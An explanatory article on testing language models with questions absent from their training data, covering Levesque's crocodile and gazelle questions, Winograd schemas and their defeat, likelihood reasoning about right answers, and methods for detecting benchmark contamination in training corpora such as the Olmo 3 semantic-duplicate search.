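# Testing language models with questions nobody has written about

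## Why ask a model something nobody has written about?

One way to test a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is to ask about a situation nobody has written about, so that it cannot repeat an answer from the text it learned from. The idea is older than these programs. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who studies how a machine can store knowledge and draw conclusions from it, asked two such questions in *Logic and the complexity of reasoning* (1988): "Could a crocodile run a steeplechase?" and "Should baseball players be allowed to glue small wings onto their caps?" He returned to both in a lecture at the 2013 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the text as *On Our Best Behaviour* (2014).

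People answer these questions at once, although they have never seen them before and cannot look up the answers. A crocodile could not run a steeplechase, because the race goes over hedges and ditches and a crocodile's legs are too short to clear the hedges. The question about the caps may take a moment longer because it looks like a trick, though Levesque assures readers that it isn't one. Wings that small would not lift anyone or help them hit a ball, so a reader who pictures the game will probably see no reason to ban them.

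### How a language model answers

Developers make a language model by running trillions of words of text through a program that predicts each word from the words before it. The program gives every possible next word a probability. Training software compares this prediction with the actual next word, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that word more probable. *How to outwit generative AI* points out that there is always a correct answer during training, which is the next word in the text. Once people start using the model, there is no longer a correct answer, because no particular word is the correct reply to "hello".

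A language model can produce answers just by predicting text. *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, an early account of OpenAI's 2020 model, describes GPT-3 as only guessing what text comes next. To get answers, the user first typed in some sample questions with their answers, so that the most likely continuation was another answer. In *What Can a Generative Language Model Answer About a Passage?*, Summers-Stay, Bonial and Voss (2021) tested reading in a similar way, by putting a question after a passage and taking the most likely continuation as the model's reply.

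In 2026, developers train models further by rewarding answers that people prefer or that software can check. The strongest models write out their reasoning before they answer. A model's training corpus is all the text it has learned from at any stage, including text that other models wrote.

### Two explanations of a right answer

A model that answers "no" to the crocodile question may have worked the situation out. To do that, it needs a world model, an internal representation of a situation and how it changes, from which it can derive answers. This representation need not be a picture or a set of sentences. *Back To The Real AI*, Marshall's review of Levesque's 2017 book on common sense, quotes the philosopher David Papineau on zebras. Papineau thinks a zebra's brain has states that represent features of its surroundings, such as a nearby lion, and that these states combine to guide what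 it does. He connects this with the ability to foresee what an action will achieve before trying it. A language model with something comparable could represent a crocodile in front of a hedge and derive what happens.

The model may instead have given a pattern answer, one that follows from which words usually go together, whatever the situation in the question. When people ask in writing whether some animal could take part in a human sport, the reply is probably "no" far more often than "yes", and a program that had learned only this would be right about the crocodile. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave a cruder example in The New Yorker's *Why Can't My Computer Understand Me?*, using a variant of Levesque's question, "Can an alligator run the hundred-metre hurdles?" Google matched the words without regard to the situation and returned information about track and field at the University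 of Florida, whose teams are the Gators.

Training a model to predict words is consistent with both explanations, because working out a situation can be a good way to predict words. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* illustrates this with a thought experiment about Randall Munroe's book *What If?*, which answers absurd questions with real physics. If someone tore out a page and asked a reader to predict the answer that was on it, an ear for Munroe's jokes would help, but the reader would have to do the physics to get the numbers right. On the other hand, a likely continuation can be false. The same discussion includes a plausible dialogue, written by GPT-3, in which Stephen Hawking gets a question about plates wrong and his questioner then gives the right answer.

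The two explanations are the ends of a range. A model might have learned from books about animals that short-legged creatures jump poorly, and apply this to the crocodile without representing a hedge. That would be more than a habit of words but less than a model of the race. *A one-question Turing test for GPT-3* has examples that are hard to place on this range. Its home-made question was which food you would use to prop a book open. After a small change of wording, GPT-3 suggested a can, with the explanation that its weight would keep the pages open. When the question was about fruit, it suggested a banana, on the grounds that its curved shape would hold the pages. The can and the reason for it are both sensible. The banana answer has the form of an explanation, but it is hard to tell whether it draws on any knowledge of bananas and books.

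A model's place in the range can also differ from question to question. *BrainBench* (2026) tested eight models on 20 kinds of trick question. The models averaged 80% on questions about the state things are in after an event, and 40% on questions where a short distance distracts from an object that has to be present. This gap doesn't directly measure how the models reached their answers, since some kinds of question are harder for any reader, but it makes a single explanation for every answer unlikely.

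Asking a question that nobody has written about rules out contamination, which is the presence of a test question, or its equivalent, in the training corpus. If the corpus contains the crocodile question together with a remark about short legs, a model can give a correct answer, and even a correct reason, without working anything out.

### The crocodile and the gazelle

It does not rule out much else, as Levesque showed with his own example. A program can answer the crocodile question correctly by what he calls a cheap trick. It has no record of a crocodile running a steeplechase, so it answers that no crocodile can. The trick uses the closed-world assumption, which computer scientists apply to databases. Whatever the database does not contain or imply counts as false. This is sensible for a railway timetable. If the timetable has no 4:15 to Leeds, no such train runs, because the people who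 compile timetables include every train.

Nobody has compiled a complete list of what animals can do, so it is more cautious to treat a missing fact as unknown (the open-world assumption) than as false (the closed-world assumption). *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tests whether language models can reason under both assumptions. It gives a model some facts, a rule for deriving more, and a statement to judge as true, false or unknown, then changes only the instructions for treating missing facts. In one example, the statement would follow from the rule, but a condition the rule requires is missing. The correct answer is "unknown" under the open-world assumption and "false" under the closed-world assumption. A program with no record of crocodiles in steeplechases, and no other relevant information, is in the same position. To get from "unknown" to "no", it needs other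 facts, such as what a crocodile's legs are like and that a steeplechase involves jumping hedges.

So the trick gives the right answer for a bad reason, which Levesque shows by replacing the animal with a gazelle. There is no record of a gazelle running a steeplechase either, so the trick gives "no" again. But gazelles are fast and jump well, and could presumably clear the hedges, so anyone who thinks the race through will change the answer. With the baseball caps, the trick does not give a definite result. A program could answer "no" because it has no record of players having permission to wear wings, or "yes" because it has no record of a rule against wings.

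The trick gives "no" to every new question about whether something can happen, not only those about crocodiles, because the records by definition don't cover new questions. People who invent unheard-of situations probably also tend to invent impossible ones, so a program with no information about animals or hedges could score close to full marks on a hundred such questions. A new question prevents a model from relying on a remembered answer, but it must also be one that simple tricks get wrong.

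People can also be right for bad reasons. A crocodile couldn't run a steeplechase because the hedges would stop it, but someone might answer "no" because they think crocodiles only waddle. London's Royal Veterinary College (RVC, 2019) reported that at least eight species can gallop and bound.

### Levesque's three guidelines

Levesque saw no easy way to find questions that no cheap trick could answer. The best he could suggest was to write a set of multiple-choice questions with great care and then study what sort of program can answer them. He gave three guidelines for the writing:

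- Make the questions Google-proof. Access to a large collection of English text should not be enough by itself.
- Avoid common templates. His example is "Is X older than Y?" Perhaps no web page compares the two people, but a program only has to connect "older" with dates of birth and look up two of them.
- Watch for wording that betrays the answer. Word order, vocabulary and grammar can all give it away.

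The crocodile question only partly meets these standards. No text answered it when Levesque first published it, but "Could an X do Y?" is a common template, and the odd pairing reveals the answer. A person who did not know the word "steeplechase" would still guess "no" from the tone.

Google-proofing has also become harder. In 2013, a question was Google-proof if a search would turn up no page with the answer. A language model has learned from much of the text that a search engine covers, and it can combine information from many pages. A question that no page answers may still be similar to text on thousands of pages. To meet the guidelines, Levesque proposed the Winograd schema, a question about a short text in which changing one word changes the right answer.

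### Why the route to an answer matters

Levesque thinks the science of AI should study intelligent behaviour itself, what it depends on and how it can be achieved, rather than a good semblance of it. On this view, how a program reaches a right answer matters. He rejects two responses to the success of simple tricks. One is that intelligence is only a bag of tricks, and the other, held by some philosophers, is that behaviour is too weak a standard for judging intelligence. Asking many questions helps distinguish intelligent behaviour from a semblance of it, since a program that uses the closed-world trick can seem to know about crocodiles until someone asks it about gazelles.

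Marshall retells a relevant argument from the 2017 book. The philosopher John Searle had imagined a man who replies in Chinese by following a manual, without understanding any Chinese. Levesque considers a manual for a much simpler task, adding twenty ten-digit numbers. There are about 10¹⁰ numbers of that length, so there are about (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ possible lists of twenty. A book with an entry for every list could not exist, since the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A few pages on how to add would be enough, but a person who memorized them would then be able to add. Levesque sees no reason why conversing in Chinese should be different.

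The argument is strong against the idea that a model looks up stored answers, but weaker against the idea that it uses tricks, because a trick needs almost no storage and can be applied to any number of questions, even if some of the answers are wrong. The argument also may not extend from sums to conversation, and Marshall himself concludes that nobody knows whether Searle was right.

Levesque also gives a practical reason. Some events are so rare that a system learning from samples may never encounter one, yet they matter a great deal when they happen. His example is a white-out, in which snow hides everything a driver normally steers by. The usual routines become dangerous, and the driver needs knowledge from elsewhere, such as the general advice to slow down or a news story about someone who got stuck in the same way. A system that has learned only which events usually follow others can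 be right on every ordinary day and fail in a white-out. A question nobody has written about poses the same kind of problem without the danger. Answering it takes common sense as John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, defined it for programs, which is the ability to deduce for themselves the immediate consequences of new information and of what they already have. The contrast between learning from samples and drawing on other knowledge is less sharp for language models than for the systems Levesque had in mind, because their training corpus includes the driving advice and the news stories. Whether they can apply that knowledge to a situation that no text describes is still an open question.

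### The question since 2013

Current models answer the crocodile question correctly, but people have now written about it. Marcus's article presented the alligator version to general readers in August 2013, and a discussion of the article on the technology news site Slashdot, *Why Computers Still Don't Understand People*, drew 277 comments.

Marcus's later questions had a similar history. In January 2020 he published a set of easy problems that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had failed. *My Bet*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried them on an advanced version of GPT-3, in the original words and in a similar new version. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* later reported that GPT-4 got every question from *My Bet* right. Commenters on the later post argued over whether the published copies had helped. One noted that the copies included GPT-3's continuations but no better ones,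 so training on them would not obviously have led GPT-4 to the right answers.

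## When does an answer tell the two explanations apart?

A right answer is evidence that a model worked the situation out only if word patterns would probably have led it to a different answer. Philosophers of science call the principle behind this the law of likelihood. *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014), a post on the blog Error Statistics, gives the philosopher Ian Hacking's 1965 version: an observation supports one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first than under the second. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which some people also use to measure the strength of the support.

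Scientists often agree on these probabilities. When they disagree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic*, the degree of support has to be stated relative to the person whose probabilities were used. Researchers can disagree in this way about language models because nobody can calculate how often a model would give a certain answer using word patterns alone. Two researchers can draw different conclusions from the same right answer if only one of them thinks the patterns would have produced it anyway.

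### Weighing a single answer

How well a right answer separates the two explanations depends on the question. Suppose, for illustration, that a model that works situations out would answer the crocodile question correctly with probability 0.95, and a model that follows word patterns would do so with probability 0.90, because "no" is the usual reply to such questions. The likelihood ratio of a right answer is then 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally probable would raise the probability of the first from 50% to about 51%.

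With the gazelle, the patterns still suggest "no", but the correct answer is "yes". This makes it a diverging question, one where the pattern answer differs from the answer reached by thinking the situation through. Suppose the probabilities of a right answer are now 0.90 and 0.10. The ratio is 9, so a right answer would move the same person from 50% to 90%. A sceptic who began at 10% would only get to 50%.

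A wrong answer about the gazelle has a probability of 0.10 under the first explanation and 0.90 under the second, so it favours word patterns by 9 to 1. A wrong answer about the crocodile has a probability of 0.05 under the first and 0.10 under the second, so it favours word patterns by 2 to 1. This is stronger evidence than a right answer about the crocodile gives for the first explanation, but it depends on small probabilities that are hard to estimate. If the probability of a right answer under the first explanation were 0.92 instead of 0.95, the ratio would be only 1.25 to 1.

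On some questions, word patterns don't favor any answer, so a model that relies on them has to guess. The table also includes invented numbers for these questions.

| Word patterns suggest | Chance of a right answer by working it out | Chance of a right answer from patterns | A right answer favours | A wrong answer favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the right answer | 0.95 | 0.90 | working it out, 1.06 to 1 | patterns, 2 to 1 |
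| nothing | 0.90 | 0.50 | working it out, 1.8 to 1 | patterns, 5 to 1 |
| the wrong answer | 0.90 | 0.10 | working it out, 9 to 1 | patterns, 9 to 1 |

When word patterns already suggest the right answer, a success is almost no evidence of how the model got there, and a failure mostly suggests that the model lacks a fact or misread the question. When the patterns suggest no answer, one success could easily be luck, but a long series of successes is unlikely to be. On a diverging question, where the patterns suggest a wrong answer, even one success is informative. A failure there shows that the model probably followed the pattern on this occasion, but not that it has no world model. A person who knows plenty about gazelles might also say "no" in a hurry. If the question allows more than two answers, it also matters which wrong answer the model gives, since one that neither explanation predicts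 is no evidence for word patterns.

### Why ten near-copies are not ten pieces of evidence

If answers are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Ten right answers to questions like the crocodile one give a ratio of about 1.7, and it would take 41 to match one right answer about the gazelle. Ten right answers to questions that patterns don't help answer give a ratio of about 357, and ten to diverging questions give 9¹⁰, or roughly 3.5 billion.

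That last figure can't be trusted without looking at the ten questions, because it assumes they are independent. This means that, under either explanation, getting one question right doesn't change the chance of getting the next one right. Suppose the other nine questions replace the gazelle with an impala, a springbok and so on. A model that got the gazelle right only because its training corpus often mentions antelopes leaping over things will get the impala right for the same reason. After the first correct answer, correct answers to the others are close to certain under both explanations. Each one multiplies the ratio by about 1, so the total stays near 9. Asking a model the same question ten times has the same limitation, since it mainly measures how consistent its answers are.

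More evidence has to come from questions with different cues. A cue is the feature of a question that triggers the pattern answer. In the gazelle question, the cue is the odd pairing of an animal with a human sport.

### Predicting the pattern answer

The test works only if the tester decides which answer the word patterns suggest before seeing the model's answer. The Error Statistics post objects to the law of likelihood on the ground that someone who keeps searching for a good fit will easily find a rival hypothesis that the data favour. Explanations based on word patterns are especially easy to find. If a model answers "no" to the gazelle question, the tester can say that its corpus linked animals in human sports with "no". If it answers "yes", the tester can say that its corpus linked gazelles with jumping. Neither answer tests an explanation that fits both. The same problem arises for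 an explanation based on world models if it attributes every mistake to carelessness.

A tester can make the prediction in advance by counting which words occur together in a large body of text. Another way is to show the model the cue alone. For example, the tester could blank out the animal, ask whether "a ____" could run a steeplechase, and see which answer the model favours. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, instead use a control question that has the same cue but describes a situation where nothing rules out the pattern answer.

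### Winograd schemas

A writer can also avoid much of the difficulty by using a minimal pair, two versions of a question that differ in a word or two and have opposite correct answers. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) traces the best-known pairs to an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, or the demonstrators if "feared" is changed to "advocated".

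Levesque turned the example into a test with the computer scientists Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern. Their paper, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, defines a Winograd schema as a pair of sentences like Winograd's, easy for people and hard to solve from statistics about words. The standard example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", and the question is which object "it" refers to. A thing doesn't fit when it is too big or its container is too small, so "it" is the trophy, but would be the suitcase if "big" were replaced with "small". Trophies and suitcases can both be big or small, so the words by themselves shouldn't favor either answer.

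The tester shows the contestant only one sentence from each pair, picked at random, and the contestant has to work out what a difficult pronoun refers to. Any clue in the words the two sentences share points to the same answer both times, so it is right exactly half the time. A program that always chooses the thing mentioned last will pick the suitcase, which is right for "small" and wrong for "big". One sentence of the pair is therefore a diverging question for any such clue, and the writer doesn't have to know what the clue is. Davis (2015), in *What can go wrong with the Winograd Schema Challenge*, calls the format a crutch for the person writing the test.

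Other schemas need more specific knowledge. In one, a large ball crashes through a table because "it" was made of either steel or styrofoam. "It" refers to the ball if the material is steel and the table if it is styrofoam, but a reader has to know what styrofoam is to work this out. In his 2013 lecture, Levesque replaced styrofoam with an invented material, XYZZY. The reader can't tell which object was made of XYZZY until they learn some facts about it, including that it is 98% air, which makes it light and buoyant. These facts make it clear that the table was made of XYZZY. A model has no statistics about the word "XYZZY" to rely on. It could perhaps recognize a description of styrofoam and go on from there, but it would still have to use the new information.

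The version without the facts is also a useful test, because the right response is that one can't tell. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Shore and colleagues in which language models could recognize an ambiguous pronoun when asked whether it was ambiguous, but still picked a referent when asked what it referred to.

### Scoring the pair

A program that always gives the same answer gets 50% of single sentences right, because it is right about one sentence in every pair. If it has to get both sentences right to earn a point, it scores 0%. A program that guesses at random also gets 50% of single sentences right, but 25% of pairs. Li and colleagues use a related score, which is zero for a model that never changes its answer.

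In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) applied pair scoring to several language models. In some tests, they replaced the pronoun with the correct noun and hid the word that differs between the two sentences, so that a model had to choose between "large" and "small" for "the trophy is too ____". BERT-base, a small Google model from 2018, got 56.5% of single sentences right but only 15.2% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. In about 83% of pairs, then, it got exactly one of the two sentences right. It had mostly chosen the same word for both, which its single-sentence score, slightly above chance, did not show.

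RoBERTa-large, a later model from Facebook, did much better on the original pronoun questions after training on similar sentences. It got 89.7% of single sentences right and 79.4% of pairs. If its mistakes were random, it would have gotten about 80% of pairs right, so the lower score on pairs doesn't suggest that RoBERTa was repeating one answer.

### Clues in the changed word

Pairing two sentences that differ in one word, so that the answer changes, doesn't help if that word is itself a clue. Levesque and colleagues give the example "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast." Replacing "fast" with "slow" changes the answer from the racecar to the bus. But racecars are associated with "fast" in people's minds and in text, so a program can answer without considering which vehicle passed the other. They recommend replacing the racecar with a delivery truck. They also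 reject a pair in which women stop taking pills because "they" were pregnant or carcinogenic, since pills can't be pregnant and women can't be carcinogenic.

The writers missed some clues. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* reports that Trichelair and colleagues, with human annotators, found 37 sentences in the standard set of 273 that could be solved by simple associations. In one, Joe has sold his house and bought a new one, and will be moving out of "it" on Thursday. In 2021, Google's estimate was 481,000 results for "moving out of his old house" and two for the same phrase with "new". Such counts are a rough guide at best. Levesque and colleagues called them notoriously unreliable, and a language model can pick up patterns much longer than a phrase.

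Elazar and colleagues therefore looked for clues by showing RoBERTa incomplete sentences. In one version they deleted the two candidates, leaving something like "doesn't fit into because it is too large". In another they kept only the part with the pronoun, "because it is too large". Nobody could answer properly from these fragments, so a model without clues would have to guess, and should get both halves of a pair right 25% of the time. RoBERTa did so for 40% of pairs in the first version and 34% in the second. Without the sentences that Trichelair's annotators had marked, the scores were 34% and 25%, so the annotators had missed some clues. RoBERTa got both halves of the trophy schema right in both versions. Elazar and colleagues suspect that it had memorized the example, which by then had appeared all over the web.

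### The defeat of the challenge

In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that the challenge would lead engineers to look for clever tricks for one narrow kind of sentence, without addressing the problem of understanding. In 2015 Davis himself warned mostly about tricks that would work only on halves of schemas. For example, there might be only finitely many schemas "up to trivial variation", and a programmer could then handle them one by one. He proposed mixing in an equal number of hard pronouns from ordinary text. A program with a perfect trick for schemas would then get all of the schemas right and half of the rest by guessing, for a total of 75%, so he suggested a pass mark of about 85%.

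Others had proposed making programs explain their answers, but Davis opposed this. People often can't explain their answers well either. Asked why a sack of potatoes on top of a bag of flour has to be moved first, most would only repeat that it is on top. Davis thought an explanation like that was probably easier to fake than the answer. He considered it extremely unlikely that statistical methods would solve the general problem of working out what hard pronouns refer to. If they did, he would be ready to believe they were enough for intelligence in general.

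The only contest took place in 2016. The speech-technology company Nuance offered a $25,000 prize, which is no longer available according to Commonsense Reasoning, the challenge's official site. Six programs tried 60 pronoun problems taken from existing texts, and the best got 58%. In 2019, OpenAI's language model GPT-2 scored 70.7% on the standard 273 sentences. Later that year, another model, RoBERTa, scored 90.1% after training on WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 similar sentences written by online workers. GPT-3 scored 88.3% in 2020. People had scored 92% on about half of those 273 sentences.

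Elazar and colleagues attribute the apparent progress to lenient scoring, leftover clues and what models learn from large training sets. The first two don't explain much of it. A program that solved the 37 marked sentences by association and guessed at the other 236 would score about 57%. RoBERTa did almost as well on the unmarked sentences as on the full set. Scoring the sentences in pairs lowered RoBERTa's result by ten points but left it far above chance.

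Training on such sentences accounts for more. Without it, RoBERTa-large got 48% of the original pairs right and 12.5% of the WinoGrande pairs, though the WinoGrande sentences are often unnatural, which may have made them harder. GPT-3 was given at most a few dozen examples, but its training corpus contained some of the schemas. Contamination may not be the full explanation either. *WinoWhat* (2025) found that models did worse on paraphrased WinoGrande sentences than on the originals, even when the originals had not been in their training data.

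Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis and Morgenstern, conclude that the test's design was mistaken. They had assumed that a program needed common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, because people seem to use it. In terms of likelihoods, they had put the chance of a right answer from word patterns at about 0.5. If patterns learned from an enormous corpus raise that chance to 0.9, a right answer is no stronger evidence of common sense than a right answer about the crocodile. A hundred schemas are plenty for telling guesswork from human performance, since a guesser is about 10³⁶ times as likely to score exactly 50 as a program that is right 95% of the time. More questions would not have helped, because the rival explanation was no longer guesswork.

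Their evidence that the models lacked common sense was indirect, such as nonsensical answers to other questions and failures to pick out the correct explanation for a right choice. It concerns the models of the time. It also leaves open the intermediate possibility that a model might, as they put it, "know" that small objects fit better in large containers when interpreting a pronoun, but be unable to use this for anything else.

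Pronouns in ordinary text have since become easy for the best models as well. Hartmann collected 174 real uses of "they" from Reddit, leaving out those that remained ambiguous, and asked whether each meant a group, one particular person or nobody in particular. The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 86.2% for the majority vote of the human annotators. By Davis's 2015 standard, this would be an important accomplishment whatever method the model used. Levesque and colleagues' claims for the schemas assumed that the answers were not yet on the web, but publishing the schemas soon put the answers there. Davis wrote another 60 schemas in the autumn of 2015 and kept them unpublished.

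## Can anyone show that a question has never been written about?

Davis could keep his last 60 schemas out of training corpora by not publishing them. That did not show that nobody else had written something similar, and to check, he would first have had to decide what counts as similar.

Take an everyday question: "Nadia hung seven pillowcases on the line at noon, and they were dry by three. How long would twenty-one pillowcases have taken?" The pattern answer is nine hours, because three times as many things often take three times as long. But pillowcases dry side by side, so the correct answer is still about three hours, as long as the line has room. Whether this question is new depends on the level at which someone compares it with earlier texts:

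- Exact wording: almost certainly new. Another writer would have had to choose the same name, numbers and times.
- Paraphrase: probably new. A paraphrase could change all the other words, but it would still ask about seven pillowcases and twenty-one.
- Underlying problem: old. People have posted the same puzzle about shirts drying in the sun, often to test language models.
- Type of problem: older still. The type includes anything that happens side by side, so that more of it takes no longer, such as eggs boiling in a pan or violinists playing a symphony.

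A question new at all four levels would be hard to understand, because readers rely on having met something of its kind before.

A training text can also help a model answer a question without containing that question. *Excess Separability* (2026) counts two such cases as contamination: the document that a test question came from, and later discussion of the test. It notes that each kind of contamination raises scores by a different amount. A laundry guide would help with the pillowcase question if it mentioned that a full line dries about as fast as a half-empty one.

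### How much text there is

Developers measure training corpora in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), Meta used about 1.8 trillion tokens for Llama 2, a model from 2023, and 15.6 trillion for Llama 3 a year later. Alibaba's Qwen models go up to 36 trillion, as Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Reasoning or Memorization?*

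The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest language models are trained on tens of trillions of words and that training datasets grow 3.7-fold a year. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, holds hundreds of trillions of words before filtering. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 76,000 years to read ten trillion words, so software has to compare the question with the text.

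### Searching for the same words

Before training a model, developers usually try to remove benchmarks, the standard question sets they will later test it on, from the training data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) collects the methods disclosed in nine model reports. Nearly all of them look for runs of words or characters that appear in both the benchmark and the training data. OpenAI looked for runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4, while Anthropic looked for runs of 20 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5. Only Google's report on Gemini 2.5 mentions comparing meanings, and it gives no details.

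A search for long runs easily misses copies with small changes, even accidental ones. The pillowcase question has 22 words. If another text contained the same question with "they were dry" changed to "all were dry", the longest shared run would be 11 words, and a 13-word search would not find it. Searching for shorter runs finds more copies but also more unrelated texts. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search for runs of eight tokens and states that the search will not find a paraphrased or translated question.

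The search also has to cover the right data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that 175 of the 450 questions in a logic test overlapped with the training data in a 13-gram search, because both came from the same collection. The original script had skipped that collection on the assumption that it was only for testing.

Outsiders can search a training corpus themselves if the developer publishes it, as the Allen Institute for AI does for its Olmo models. Reading through trillions of tokens for every phrase would take too long, so the tool infini-gram (2024) builds an index in advance. The index lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. To find a phrase, infini-gram checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion tokens. OLMoTrace (2025) starts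 from a model's answer and shows which passages of the training data match parts of it word for word.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, compressed this kind of index enough to search 46 terabytes of text, mostly from the web. They cut each benchmark question into overlapping 50-character strings and called it "dirty" if at least 80% of the strings appeared in a corpus. When checked against one widely used corpus, 28% of the questions they sampled from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, were dirty, as were 33% of those from ARC-Challenge, a school science test. They found no dirty WinoGrande sentences in any of the four corpora they compared. That result covers only exact copies, since even a difference in capital letters prevents a match.

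Some new questions soon appeared on the web. The two older corpora contained none of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, but a web crawl from January 2025 contained three of them.

A match doesn't always mean contamination, either. "Where do you buy vegetables?", from a test of common sense, matched a page of disconnected dialogue unrelated to shopping. False alarms like this were about 3% of the dirty questions in the 2025 crawl. Another 30% appeared there without their answers, so a model could have learned the wording from those pages but not the answers.

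### Searching for the same meaning

A search can also accept near-matches. In *SoftMatcha 2*, Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) built a search that allows similar words in place of the original ones, and small insertions and deletions. They tried it on 2,564 benchmark questions and a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. Exact matching flagged 338 questions (13.2%). The looser search flagged 36 more, and the researchers read these and judged 29 to be real matches.

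Eleven of the 29 were the same problem with different numbers. One benchmark question asks for the larger of two numbers that add up to 25 and differ by 11. The corpus had the same question with 139 and 19, followed by the solution. Copying that answer would give 79 instead of 18, so a model that benefits from this text must have learned the method. But the search compares text word by word, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States", let alone a question about shirts drying in the sun with the same question about pillowcases on a line.

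To rely less on exact wording, researchers compare texts using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. Software compares two lists a and b by their cosine similarity, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Developers have begun to use embeddings this way themselves. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on small models for robots and other devices, describes an embedding search of the data used in the later stages of training.

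Similar embeddings don't guarantee that two texts pose the same problem. The pillowcase question would probably be closer to a page about drying bed linen than to the orchestra puzzle, though only the puzzle requires the same reasoning. So a person or another language model has to read the closest texts and judge whether they pose the same problem, but nobody reads the texts that the search ranks lower.

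### The search of Olmo 3's training data

In February 2026, Spiesberger and colleagues reported the largest search of this kind so far. They looked for semantic duplicates, which are training texts that pose or solve the same problem as a test question in different words. They counted a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item.

The researchers computed embeddings for a 1% sample of the text from Olmo 3's main training phase and for all the data from its later phases, about 260 gigabytes. For each test problem, they took the 100 closest texts from each of five datasets and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each text duplicated the problem. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, rechecked the texts that Flash flagged.

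Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one semantic duplicate for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming competitions, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises. When they applied the published filters to these duplicates, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. All the filters together removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. The Olmo team had already filtered the data by standard methods, which may have removed some easily caught copies and so made the filters look worse than they are.

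Word-for-word copies had also survived. One of the later datasets contained at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported a score. The team has since fixed this.

Spiesberger and colleagues call their percentages lower bounds, partly because the first judge missed many real duplicates. On 190 hand-labelled pairs, it missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training problem was a more general version of the test problem. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. But false matches matter more here than missed pairs, because one match in hundreds is enough for a problem to count as duplicated. If a judge wrongly accepted 5% of pairs, independently each time, a problem without duplicates would have a more than 99% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of at least one false match in 100 comparisons. The real error is probably much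 smaller, since the only CodeForces pairs wrongly accepted in the labelled sample were easier versions of the test problem, and the second judge should have caught some of those. Even so, 76% is better read as an estimate than as a minimum. Counting only the closest match avoids most of this error, and by that count 28% of CodeForces problems and 90% of MBPP problems had a duplicate.

The answer also depends on how broadly one defines "the same problem". In 63% of the CodeForces pairs, the two problems were different but could be solved by the same algorithm, while only 10% of the pairs were ordinary paraphrases. In one MBPP exercise, the task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. In its duplicate, the task is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. The two are the same if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as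 −1, but someone who knew the second problem would still have to notice this. A sceptic could say that the exercise is not new, and a defender of the model could reply that noticing the connection is a good example of working something out.

### What duplicates do to a score

Spiesberger and colleagues then tested whether such duplicates help. They split each benchmark in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 (trained the finished model a little further) on duplicates of one half only. They tested it on the original questions from both halves. They also tested it on a control benchmark, a different test of a similar skill, to see whether it had improved in general. The table shows its accuracy in percent, with a range where they tried several kinds of semantic duplicate.

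| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies: trained half / other half | Semantic duplicates: trained half / other half | Control, before and after semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 85.7–87.5 / 86.0–87.9 | 28.3, then 28.3–29.8 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 28.0–39.2 / 28.4–36.8 | 50.1, then 49.3–50.7 |
| MBPP (programming) | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 | 55.3, then 67.0 |

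After training on duplicates of half the murder mysteries, Olmo 3 improved by about 20 points on both halves. So a question with no duplicate in the corpus can still become easier if the corpus contains duplicates of other questions of the same type. In terms of the four levels, the questions in the half without duplicates posed new underlying problems of a familiar type. Training on texts that only had similar embeddings changed the score by less than three points.

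Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, meaning a gain that extends to the rest of a benchmark but not to related ones. They acknowledge that the evidence that it doesn't extend to related benchmarks is weaker. The control for the mysteries was a set of detective stories on which Olmo 3 scored 28%, and guessing would give about 24%. A real improvement might not show up on a test that hard. The control for the logic puzzles was a set of science questions. With MBPP, the control score rose by 12 points, which looks like a broader gain in programming skill. Semantic duplicates hardly raised the score on the logic puzzles, and one kind lowered it.

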